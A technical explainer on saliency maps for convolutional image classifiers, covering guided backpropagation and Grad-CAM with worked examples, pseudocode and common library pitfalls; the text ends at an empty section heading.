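# Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation: how to compute the maps, check them and read them

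## Saliency maps and the gradient methods that came first

A saliency map is an image-shaped array that scores each pixel or region of a picture by its supposed importance to a neural network's output. Researchers make these maps mostly for image classifiers, to find out which part of a photograph led to a label, and they usually display the scores as colours over the photograph. Two of the best-known methods are guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) at the University of Freiburg proposed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, and Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech proposed Grad-CAM in the paper of the same name. Both methods compute derivatives of the network's output, and each modifies an older method.

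### What a convolutional network computes

Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation were designed for convolutional neural networks, which process an image through a stack of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one with eight layers, which takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters, each a small block of learned weights, 7 pixels wide and 7 high, that slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Each filter produces a grid of values called a feature map, and each value in it is called an activation. The ReLU function, max(x, 0), then leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Finally, max pooling keeps the largest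 value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps to 55 by 55.

Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's feature maps, and its filters respond to larger and more specific things. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and colour edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, and dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth. The fifth layer ends with 256 maps of 6 by 6 values. Fully connected layers, in which every unit has a weight for every input, turn those 9,216 numbers into one class score (or logit) per class. A class score can be any real number. The softmax function converts the scores S into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k).

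Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the probabilities lie from the correct label, and backpropagation finds the derivative of that loss with respect to every weight. It works backward through the layers, using the chain rule to multiply the derivatives from the layer above by each layer's own. At a ReLU, a derivative passes if the forward activation was positive and becomes zero otherwise. At a max-pooling layer, it goes only to the position that held the maximum. Training doesn't use derivatives for the pixels because it doesn't change the image, so the backward pass stops before reaching them, as Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) point out in their review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*. To make a saliency map, one starts the backward pass from a class score instead of the loss and continues it to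 the image.

### The input gradient

The result of that pass is the input gradient, the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a saliency map for large image classifiers. A network's class score is a complicated function of the image, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

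S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

The vector w holds one number per pixel and colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest of the three channels at each pixel. Computing the map takes a single backward pass. They differentiated the class score rather than the softmax probability, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They gave this reason when describing a related technique that generates an image typical of a class.

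A model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, illustrates what w measures. Let w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 1, and let the input be x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 3, so that f = 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. The gradient is (5, 1). It correctly ranks x₁ first for small changes, because a step of 0.1 raises the output by 0.5 in x₁ and by 0.1 in x₂. Yet x₂ supplied 3 of the 3.5 points. The products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ give each input's contribution to the score, and they rank x₂ first. Simonyan and colleagues introduced their map with a linear model and took the size of the weights as the importance of the pixels. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad* that the product of weight and input makes sense if importance means contribution to the total.

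Multiplying the gradient by the image gives every pixel with the value 0 a score of 0, so if 0 encodes black, a map for a black ball on a white background leaves out the ball. Sharp edges in the image also appear in the product, even where the gradient has none.

Sensitivity and contribution differ more in a non-linear network. For example, g(x) = min(x, 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 3, but it is flat at x = 3, so its gradient there is zero. This is called saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of feature attribution methods, lists it as a persistent defect of the raw gradient, because a feature can change the prediction substantially and still receive a value near zero.

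Display choices affect how readable a saliency map is. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels can have gradients so much larger than the rest that the map looks almost entirely black, so they capped the values at the 99th percentile. Whether to keep the sign of the gradient depends on the data. In a set of handwritten digits that are always white, a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. In ordinary photographs, the sign would depend on whether a ball is darker or lighter than its background, and taking absolute values gave clearer maps.

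### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

Even with these precautions, an input gradient map typically shows a rough concentration of bright pixels around the object and bright dots scattered everywhere else. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) collects three explanations from earlier work. The network may really depend on the scattered pixels. Saturation may have made the gradient small at the pixels that matter. Or the gradient may change sharply between nearly identical images, so that its value at any single image means little.

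Smilkov and colleagues tested whether the gradient jumps between nearly identical images. They gradually moved one image in a random direction, by so little that a person could not tell the first picture from the last. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel swung widely. The ReLU accounts for part of this. A network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at the border to the next.

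Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this about 50 times and averages the maps. They had no ground truth, so they judged the results by eye, and noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values looked best. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the average (with signs kept) is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, so a cleaner SmoothGrad map describes a slightly different function from the one that classified the image.

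Some of the noise comes from the network rather than the picture. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example in which a 2 by 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16 by 16 image two pixels at a time. Each pixel meets exactly one weight, and the gradient of the summed output with respect to that pixel is that weight. The map is therefore a regular pattern of 1s and −1s, which is the same for any image because the operation is linear. Max pooling adds its own pattern, since it passes each derivative to one position and leaves the neighbours at zero. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) reports that replacing max pooling with average pooling greatly reduced the fine-grained fluctuation in the gradients, and concludes that max pooling appears to be a primary source of it. Depth may contribute too. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) showed that gradients in plain deep ReLU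 networks increasingly resemble white noise as layers are added. The effect is much weaker in residual networks, where extra connections carry signals past layers. That analysis covers networks before training, so it does not settle what happens in a trained classifier.

Training also affects how noisy gradient maps are. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The maps are noisy after ordinary training but sparse after training on images with small worst-case disturbances. Since the architecture and the differentiation are the same, the difference must come from the weights. At least part of the noise therefore accurately describes how an ordinarily trained network responds to tiny changes in the image. This doesn't show whether those responses affect the network's decisions, and *Training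 Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model.

### The deconvnet and class activation mapping

Guided backpropagation developed from the deconvnet, a backward pass that Zeiler and Fergus used to see what activates a single unit in a network. They ran an image forward, kept one activation in a chosen layer and set all others in that layer to zero. Then they worked back to the pixels one layer at a time. To undo max pooling, they put each value back where the maximum had been, using positions ("switches") recorded during the forward pass. They then applied a ReLU to the reconstructed signal and convolved it with the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

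Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with the gradient. The two agree for convolution and max pooling and differ only at the ReLU, where the deconvnet keeps positive backward signals and ignores the forward activation.

Springenberg and colleagues had replaced all max pooling in their network with convolutions that move two pixels at a time. This left no switches for the deconvnet to record, and for the higher layers it no longer produced sharp, recognisable structure. They introduced guided backpropagation to fix this, and it also changes only the rule at the ReLU.

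Zeiler and Fergus also gave early evidence that an accurate picture of what excites a strong feature can miss what the class score depends on. Besides running the deconvnet, they slid a grey square over the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. In one photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

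Grad-CAM comes from work on locating objects. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed the fully connected layers from several well-known networks. The altered networks average each of the last feature maps to a single number, and one linear layer turns these averages into class scores. That layer has one weight for each pair of feature map and class. Class activation mapping (CAM) multiplies each feature map by its weight for a chosen class and adds the results to make a heatmap for that class.

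A CAM heatmap changes with the class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part. Zhou and colleagues also drew boxes around the marked regions and scored them against boxes drawn by people, allowing five guesses per image. With the GoogLeNet network, the error was 43.0 per cent for CAM and 50.6 per cent for input gradients. This score measures how well a map covers the object, not how well it shows what the network used.

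The networks altered for CAM needed further training, and GoogLeNet's top-1 error rose from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent. CAM also works only on networks that end in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. Selvaraju and colleagues removed this restriction by taking the weights from gradients, which requires no change to the network.

### What people ask of a map

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted a good visual explanation to be both finely detailed and class-discriminative. Input gradients, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation give a value for every pixel and can show details such as whiskers or stripes. CAM heatmaps are coarser. A typical one has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. A class-discriminative map highlights the object that matches the chosen class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly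 the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer", while Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the first and the dog for the second.

Selvaraju et al. also measured a visualization's faithfulness, which they defined as its "ability to accurately explain the function learned by the model". A faithful map marks what the network relied on. They expected more faithful maps to be harder to read, because a fully faithful explanation would describe the entire model, which is too much to take in at a glance.

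People easily mistake a plausible map, which marks what a person would expect, for a faithful one, which marks what the classifier used. Ayyar and colleagues recall an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. A faithful map for this classifier marks the snow, which looks wrong to most viewers. If the map marked the animal's face instead, they would be more likely to trust a classifier that calls a husky a wolf whenever it stands in snow. Viewers can't tell whether a map is faithful just by looking at it. They have to change the image or the network and see what happens.

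### How the two methods became standard

Guided backpropagation soon became easy to obtain, and its maps were attractive. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) put it into a shared software library with the deconvnet and the input gradient, and its maps were the sharpest in their side-by-side pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues used it as a baseline in their studies with human viewers and multiplied it with Grad-CAM to produce Guided Grad-CAM. Smilkov and colleagues then compared SmoothGrad with it.

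By 2026 the CAM family had grown large. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers that develop or examine such methods and call the gradient-based ones "the reference point for most CAM research". They left out papers that only apply Grad-CAM, so their count is a poor measure of how many people use it, and they cover guided backpropagation only in connection with Grad-CAM. Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, a study of software that detects faked videos, call Grad-CAM the most widely used explanation technique for convolutional networks, though they give no count. They add that forensic analysts routinely trust the flag on a clip because its heatmap looks plausible.

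## Computing a guided backpropagation map

Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation while studying whether image classifiers need max pooling. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best network without max pooling had an error of 9.08 per cent when trained without data augmentation (extra images made by shifting or flipping the originals). The same design with max pooling had an error of 9.74 per cent. On ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes, a larger network's first guess was wrong 41.2 per cent of the time (its top-1 error), close to the 40.7 per cent of a well-known 2012 network with about six times as many parameters.

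Springenberg and colleagues then wanted to see what the ImageNet network had learned. It also had no max pooling, so the deconvnet had no switches to use. In the first three layers, the deconvnet still produced a clear pattern for each filter without any input image. It failed in higher layers, they explain, because a filter there responds to many patches that look different, so no single pattern can represent it and the reconstruction has to start from a particular image. Switches supply information about that image. Guided backpropagation gets similar information from the ReLUs, because the image also determines which of them are active.

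"Striving for Simplicity" compares guided backpropagation with the deconvnet. The comparison required a network with switches, so 2 by 2 max pooling replaced the convolutions' two-pixel steps in the trained network. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. The paper acknowledges that adding the pooling only after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so it repeats the comparison on CaffeNet, which had max pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

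All of this evidence was visual. Springenberg and colleagues showed reconstructions for a few images, four of them for the last convolutional layer, and judged them by how sharp and recognisable they were. They did not measure whether the marked pixels mattered to the activation, for example by covering them and running the network again.

### Three rules for the ReLU

The input gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation differ in what they do at a ReLU. Let x be the value that enters the ReLU on the forward pass, and let p be the backward signal that arrives from the layer above. The signal that continues to the layer below is:

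- **Gradient:** p if x > 0, otherwise 0.
- **Deconvnet:** p if p > 0, otherwise 0.
- **Guided backpropagation:** p if x > 0 and p > 0, otherwise 0.

A negative p means that raising this unit would lower the output. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to exclude such units from the map because they reduce the activation it is supposed to explain. The ordinary gradient includes them, and their contributions partly cancel the positive ones in lower layers.

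Springenberg and colleagues write that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation "do not compute a true gradient but rather an imputed version". If the gradient at a pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. You can't predict the change in score this way from a guided value of 2, and the score may even fall.

Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain the rule in terms of paths through the network. A pixel stands out in the map only if every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive along at least one path from that pixel to the output. A pixel can also raise the output by activating a feature that suppresses another feature. Joshi and Guerzhoy treat this as evidence that something is absent from the photograph. A photograph lacks far more features than it contains, so they think it makes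 more sense to show the ones that are present.

The rule applies to the sum of the signals that reach a ReLU, not to each signal separately, so the description in terms of paths is slightly too strict. If +2 arrives along one path and −1 along another, an active unit passes on +1, so the negative path still affects the result. There is also no ReLU between the first convolution and the image. A positive signal multiplied by a negative filter weight in that convolution contributes a negative value to the pixel, so a guided map normally contains both positive and negative values.

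### An example with two classes

A network with two inputs and three hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Let the input be (x₁, x₂) = (1, 2). Before the ReLU, the hidden units have these values:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3
h₂ = x₁ − x₂ = −1
h₃ = −x₁ + 2x₂ = 3

The ReLU sets the second hidden unit's output to zero. Class A's weights on the three hidden units are (1, 2, −0.8), so its score is 3 + 0 − 2.4 = 0.6. Class B's weights are (0.5, −1, −2), so its score is 1.5 − 0 − 6 = −4.5.

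For class A, the backward signals that reach the three ReLUs are the weights 1, 2 and −0.8. The gradient keeps the first and third, because those units are active, and multiplies each by the unit's own input weights, which gives 1 × (1, 1) − 0.8 × (−1, 2) = (1.8, −0.6). The deconvnet keeps the first and second, because those signals are positive, giving 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (3, −1). This includes the second unit, which was inactive and contributed nothing to the score. Only the first unit is both active and receiving a positive signal, so guided backpropagation gives 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1). The class B values in the table come from the same steps.

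| | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1.8, −0.6) | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Class B | (2.5, −3.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Most programs divide a map by its largest value before displaying it. Both guided maps then become (1, 1), so the pictures for A and B look the same, although the network scores the two classes very differently. The weights in this example were chosen to produce that result, and other weights would usually give two different maps. Selvaraju and colleagues got nearly identical guided maps for a cat and a dog from a deep network, where the reasons are more complicated.

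The information is lost at the third hidden unit, which is active and lowers both scores, by 0.8 per unit of activation for A and by 2 for B. The guided rule discards this unit's signal in both cases because it is negative. Only the first unit remains, and it treats the two inputs alike.

The guided map for A also gives x₂ a positive value, the same as for x₁. But raising x₂ from 2 to 2.1 changes the values of the active hidden units to 3.1 and 3.2, and the score of A falls from 0.6 to 0.54. This fall matches the gradient of −0.6 exactly, since −0.6 × 0.1 = −0.06.

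### From the class score to the map

In outline, a program that computes a guided map for one image does the following:

```
put the trained network in evaluation mode
replace the backward rule at every ReLU:
    signal_below = signal_above   where x > 0 and signal_above > 0
                 = 0              elsewhere

scores = network(image)
s = scores[chosen_class]          # or one activation in a hidden layer
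g = backward pass from s to the image, starting with the value 1
                                  # g has 3 x height x width values

m = largest |g| over the three colour channels at each pixel
m = m / (99th percentile of m), with values above 1 cut to 1
restore the ordinary ReLU rule
```

The output to explain has to be a single number. In Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, users select this output by setting a target. For a classifier, the target is the index of a class, and each image in a batch can have a different target. According to Captum's *FAQ*, users can explain several outputs together by wrapping the network in a function that adds them up. Captum also has a version of guided backpropagation that starts from a hidden unit, which is closer to how Springenberg and colleagues used the method.

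Guided maps for the same class can differ depending on whether the network returns class scores or softmax probabilities. The code example in Captum's documentation uses a classifier that returns probabilities. With only two classes, softmax makes the backward signals at the hidden units proportional to the difference between the two classes' weights. In the example above, that difference is (0.5, 3, 1.2) for A. The third unit's signal is now positive, and the guided map becomes proportional to (−0.7, 2.9) instead of (1, 1). For B, all three signals are negative, so the guided rule removes them and the map is blank.

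The starting value matters for a similar reason. Like Zeiler and Fergus, Springenberg and colleagues started the backward pass from the value of a single activation. That activation came from a ReLU, so it could not be negative, and starting from 5 instead of 1 only makes the map five times as large. A class score, however, can be negative. Starting from B's score of −4.5 reverses the sign of every signal, so the guided rule keeps the third unit and drops the first, and the map is (−9, 18). Starting from 1 avoids this reversal.

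Captum changes the ReLU rule with hooks, which are functions that PyTorch runs whenever a backward signal passes through a chosen part of the network. A hook on a ReLU receives the signal from before and after the ReLU's ordinary derivative is applied. The later signal is already zero wherever the unit was inactive, so the hook can produce guided backpropagation by setting the negative values to zero as well, without using the forward activation. A code comment in the online notes *Appendix: Guided Backprop* explains this. For the deconvnet, the hook sets the negative values of the earlier signal to zero and passes the result down. Captum implements both methods in one class, and they differ in a single setting.

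Other libraries replace the ReLUs. AUCMEDI, a toolkit for classifying medical images, copies the model and gives the copy a ReLU with a custom gradient. SignXAI also builds a separate guided model. Xplique's *Guided Backpropagation* writes the rule as the backward signal multiplied by two indicator functions, one for the activation and one for the signal. All of these should give the same map if they apply the rule to every ReLU.

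### How signs and normalization change the picture

The backward pass produces three signed numbers per pixel, which a program must convert to a colour or a shade of grey. Ozbulak (2019), in *PyTorch CNN Visualizations*, displays guided maps in four ways: in colour, as a single-channel saliency map, with only the positive values, and with only the negative values. mlbaselines' *Saliency Map* describes a class that also offers separate positive and negative maps, as well as the gradient multiplied by the image. One backward pass produces all of these versions, though they can look like results from different methods.

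*GuidedGradCam on EfficientNet*, a 2021 thread on the PyTorch forum, gives an example of how large the effect is. A user had multiplied a guided map by a Grad-CAM map in Captum for a photograph of a skin lesion. The values ran from −0.388 to 0.268, with a mean close to zero. The table shows the brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that three common choices give to −0.388, 0 and 0.268.

| Value in the map | Stretch the full range to 0–1 | Take absolute values, divide by the largest | Keep positive values, divide by the largest |
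|---|---|---|---|
| −0.388 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.268 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |

Rescaling the map's values to the full display range leaves pixels with values near zero mid-grey, so the object appears as an embossed outline. Taking absolute values turns the background black and makes strongly negative pixels bright, whereas keeping only positive values turns those pixels black too. The picture is hard to interpret if its caption omits which method was used.

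The user in the thread made none of these choices. Their code passed the signed values to a function that multiplies them by 255 and stores them as bytes, which can't hold negative numbers. Stretching the range first gave a picture that looked like other Guided Grad-CAM maps, although the user still found it "not very informative".

*Appendix: Guided Backprop* instead subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by 0.1, adds 0.5 and cuts off anything outside 0 to 1. An average value becomes mid-grey, and only values more than five standard deviations from the mean are cut off. One extreme pixel therefore affects the rest of the picture less than it does when a program divides by the maximum.

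The map also depends on whether you take absolute values before or after combining the color channels. If a pixel has the values 0.3, −0.3 and 0 in its red, green and blue channels, adding them gives 0 and hides the pixel, while taking the largest absolute value gives 0.3. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value for input gradients, and it is a reasonable default for guided maps of ordinary photographs.

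Scaling each map separately also removes differences in overall strength, so a map whose largest value is 0.00001 gets the same range of brightness as one whose largest value is 1. To compare two classes or two networks, one can scale both maps by the same number and print the original minimum and maximum next to them. In the two-class example, this would make the map for A twice as bright as the map for B, but it would not restore the negative evidence that the backward pass discarded.

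The finished map is usually black with a few bright outlines, and it is easy to make up a story about what the network saw. Joshi and Guerzhoy trained a network to detect which way up a photograph is, and it was right for 98.5 per cent of the test images in a standard set of scenes. For an indoor photograph that it oriented correctly, the guided map showed the outline of a light fixture. For an upside-down photograph that it took to be upright, the map showed a wine glass, and they suggested that the network had mistaken the glass for a light fixture. They called such interpretations "necessarily speculative", yet they wrote in their conclusion that they had shown that the network uses object detections. The map is compatible with that idea, but they could have tested it by painting out the glass and running the network again.

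### ReLUs that the program misses

The most common technical fault is that the program changes only some of the ReLUs, or none. In PyTorch, a ReLU can be a module, which is an object that belongs to the network, or a function call in the code for the forward pass. Both compute max(x, 0), but Captum can attach its hooks only to modules, and it looks only for those of type torch.nn.ReLU.

A ReLU called as a function therefore keeps its ordinary derivative, and Captum still returns a map of the right size without an error. If all the ReLUs are function calls, that map is exactly the input gradient. If only some are, it is a mixture that corresponds to no published method. Captum's documentation warns about this for both guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, but the program can't detect the problem. The only message it prints during a run is a general one that it is setting hooks on ReLU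 activations.

Some well-known networks have this problem. The README reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Saliency Methods* describes code for models from torchvision, PyTorch's collection of standard networks. It lists VGG, ResNet and DenseNet as tested, but users of Inception and GoogLeNet must first replace the ReLU function calls with modules.

The pytorch-grad-cam library offers guided backpropagation through a wrapper named GuidedBackpropReLUModel. The library's PyPI page for version 1.5.7, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, shows how to call the wrapper and prepare the result for display with the function deprocess_image. Unlike Captum's documentation, the page has no warning about function calls or about activations other than ReLU. It also lists support for vision transformers, which commonly use GELU, so a reader could easily assume that this support includes guided backpropagation.

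Two other libraries handle ReLUs differently. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, temporarily replaces modules whose names contain "relu", so a ReLU module with another name would keep its ordinary derivative. TorchRay, a library from Facebook, changes the backward ReLU function while a block of code runs. Its documentation includes an example that calls relu as a function inside such a block, so function calls are a problem for hooks, not for guided backpropagation itself.

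Some programmers create one ReLU module and use it after every layer. In *Guided backprop*, another thread on the PyTorch forum, a user proposes this as a way to replace function calls, but is "not sure how I'd discover if it was behaving as expected". Sharing the module should be harmless with hooks like Captum's, which only set negative values in the backward signal to zero and need nothing from the forward pass. But if a program saves the forward activation in the module, each use overwrites the previous value, and the backward pass then tests most layers against the wrong activations. Captum's *FAQ* warns against reusing modules for DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a reference input. For guided backpropagation, it requires only that activations be modules rather than function calls.

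In-place ReLUs save memory by writing their output over their input, which can also conflict with PyTorch's backward hooks. The guided rule itself still works, since the output is positive exactly where the input was. A user in *Replacing all ReLU(inplace=True) with ReLU(inplace=False) for all pretrained models* wanted one solution for VGG-16, ResNet and other networks, and found that a suggested tool for rewriting the network didn't work for ReLUs nested inside larger blocks. A loop over all the network's modules, including nested ones, can set `inplace=False` on every ReLU.

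Captum can't run guided backpropagation on models compiled with PyTorch's JIT, because these models do not support hooks. It does support models spread over several processors.

### GELU, SiLU and other activations

Many newer networks do not use ReLU. SiLU, also known as Swish, computes x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than x. Both look like a ReLU with a rounded corner, but they give small negative outputs for negative inputs. Joshi and Guerzhoy point out that with such functions a feature is no longer simply activated or depressed, a distinction the guided rule depends on.

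A programmer extending the rule to activation functions such as SiLU has to choose between versions that give different results. One version could block the signal wherever x is negative. Another could multiply the signal by the slope of the activation function, as the ordinary gradient does, and then remove negative results. SiLU's slope at x = −0.5 is about 0.26, so a signal of p = 1 becomes 0 in the first version and 0.26 in the second. At x = −2 the slope is about −0.09, so the second version turns a signal of p = −1 into +0.09 and keeps it, although the original rule exists to stop negative signals. Springenberg and colleagues give no formula for these cases. Their largest CIFAR-10 network used leaky ReLUs, which pass a small fraction of negative values, but they made their guided maps for networks with ordinary ReLUs.

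Captum does not change how gradients pass through these activations, so its guided backpropagation function returns the plain input gradient for a network that contains only SiLU or GELU. The user with the skin photographs suspected that this was the problem, since EfficientNet uses Swish. Replacing every Swish with a ReLU in the trained network produced a completely black image. The replacement changes what the network computes, so a map made this way would not explain the network that was trained. The user then retrained the network with ReLUs. This makes the guided rule valid, but the map explains the retrained network, which may rely on different parts of the image than the original.

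To detect the worst of these faults, one can compute the input gradient and the guided map for the same image and class score, then subtract one from the other before any normalization. If the difference is zero everywhere, the program has almost certainly changed no ReLU. A nonzero difference shows only that it changed at least one, so it also helps to count the ReLU modules and compare that number with the ReLUs in the forward code. The two-class network above can serve as a test of the library itself. For class A, a correct program returns (1, 1), while (1.8, −0.6) means it missed the ReLU and (3, −1) means it computed the deconvnet.

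## Computing a Grad-CAM map and combining it with guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation carries a signal back to the pixels, while Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at that layer to weight each feature map by its importance to the chosen class. The resulting heatmap has the same height and width as the layer's feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues preferred the last convolutional layers because their features are specific enough to tell objects apart and still keep the spatial information that fully connected layers lose.

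### From CAM to Grad-CAM

CAM follows from the way its network computes a class score. Let A^k_ij be the activation of feature map k in row i and column j, Z the number of cells in a feature map, and w_k^c the linear layer's weight for map k and class c. The class score is then:

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

Changing the order of the sums gives:

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ( Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij )

The expression in brackets gives one number per cell, and these numbers form the CAM heatmap, L_CAM = Σ_k w_k^c A^k. Their average is the class score (apart from a constant that many networks add), so a CAM heatmap divides the score among the cells.

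Grad-CAM replaces these weights with the average gradient over each feature map:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c / ∂A^k_ij

L_Grad-CAM = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c A^k )

Selvaraju and colleagues call this weight a partial linearization of the network above the chosen layer. It treats the class score as a linear function of the feature maps, with the same slope at every position in a map. Averaging the gradients removes the information about where they were large, so the heatmap can mark regions the network did not use. The final ReLU keeps only cells where the weighted sum is positive, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show what raises the class score. They write that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture.

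On a CAM network, the new weights agree with the old ones up to a constant factor. Raising one cell of feature map k by a small amount raises the map's average by 1/Z of that amount, and the score by w_k^c/Z of it. The derivative is therefore w_k^c/Z at every cell, and so is its average:

α_k^c = w_k^c / Z

The main text of the Grad-CAM paper gives the two weights as equal, but an appendix derives the factor 1/Z. For a 14 by 14 feature map, Z is 196. Dividing every weight by 196 makes no difference once the program divides the heatmap by its largest value, so the two heatmaps differ only where the ReLU removes negative cells. The factor does matter when comparing raw values from layers of different sizes.

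### An example with two feature maps

Suppose that the chosen layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with these activations and gradients:

```
A1 = [ 2   0 ]      gradient for A1 = [ 4   0 ]
     [ 0   2 ]                        [ 0   0 ]

A2 = [ 0   3 ]      gradient for A2 = [ 0  -2 ]
     [ 0   0 ]                        [ 0   0 ]
```

The weight of A1 is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, and the weight of A2 is (0 − 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = −0.5. The weighted sum is 1 × A1 − 0.5 × A2 = [[2, −1.5], [0, 2]], where each inner pair of brackets holds one row. The ReLU sets −1.5 to zero, which leaves the map [[2, 0], [0, 2]].

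To lay the map over the photograph, the program enlarges it, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new position with a weighted average of the nearest cells. Enlarging the example to 3 by 3 while keeping the corners fixed gives:

```
[ 2   1   0 ]
[ 1   1   1 ]
[ 0   1   2 ]
```

Five of the nine values are 1, a value that no cell had before. This step produces the smooth slopes in a Grad-CAM picture.

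The ReLU belongs before the enlargement. If the program enlarges the weighted sum first, the value halfway between 2 and −1.5 is 0.25 instead of 1, and the bright region shrinks. In outline, the whole computation is:

```
run the image forward and keep the feature maps A of the chosen layer
s = class score of the chosen class
G = gradient of s with respect to A          # ordinary ReLU rule
alpha[k] = mean of G[k] over all its cells
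L = max(0, sum over k of alpha[k] * A[k])
if the largest value in L is 0: report an empty map and stop
enlarge L to the size of the image
divide L by its largest value
```

The check for an empty map prevents a division by zero, which occurs when no cell has a positive sum.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of one backward pass per image. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) reports that Grad-CAM took 30 minutes on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50. Score-CAM, which runs the network again for every feature map in the layer, took over 32 hours.

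### Locating objects

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on ImageNet's localization challenge, which requires a class and a box around the object. They computed a map for each predicted class, kept the pixels above 15 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. An image counts as an error if the class is wrong or the box fits the object badly. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

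| Method | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM on a VGG-16 altered for it | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Input gradient on VGG-16 | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| c-MWP on VGG-16 | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 |

The last method, Zhang and colleagues' contrastive marginal winning probability, passes probabilities backward through the network instead of derivatives. All these numbers come from the Grad-CAM preprint, probably the March 2017 revision, not the 2019 journal article. They are nearly ten years old and cover one family of networks, so they are best treated as historical results.

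Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM in the first column comes from classification. VGG-16 classified 69.62 per cent of the images correctly. The Grad-CAM box was wrong for 26.13 per cent of all images despite a correct class, or 37.5 per cent of the correctly classified images. For CAM, the same calculation gives 23.80 out of 66.60, or 35.7 per cent. CAM's boxes were slightly better, but altering the network for CAM had made it a worse classifier. CAM also had the lower top-5 localization error.

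Selvaraju and colleagues also used the pointing game, a test devised by Zhang and colleagues. In the original version, a method scores a hit if the brightest point of its map for a named object in the picture lies on that object. This version does not penalise a method for marking something when the named object is absent. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore computed maps for the network's five most probable classes and let a method reject a class if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class also counted as a hit. With a GoogLeNet network adapted to COCO, a set of everyday scenes with several objects each, Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent and c-MWP 60.30 per cent.

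Both tests give a map a higher score for finding the object, whether or not the network relied on it. For this reason, Cai left localization measures out of a comparison of CAM methods.

### What each step contributes

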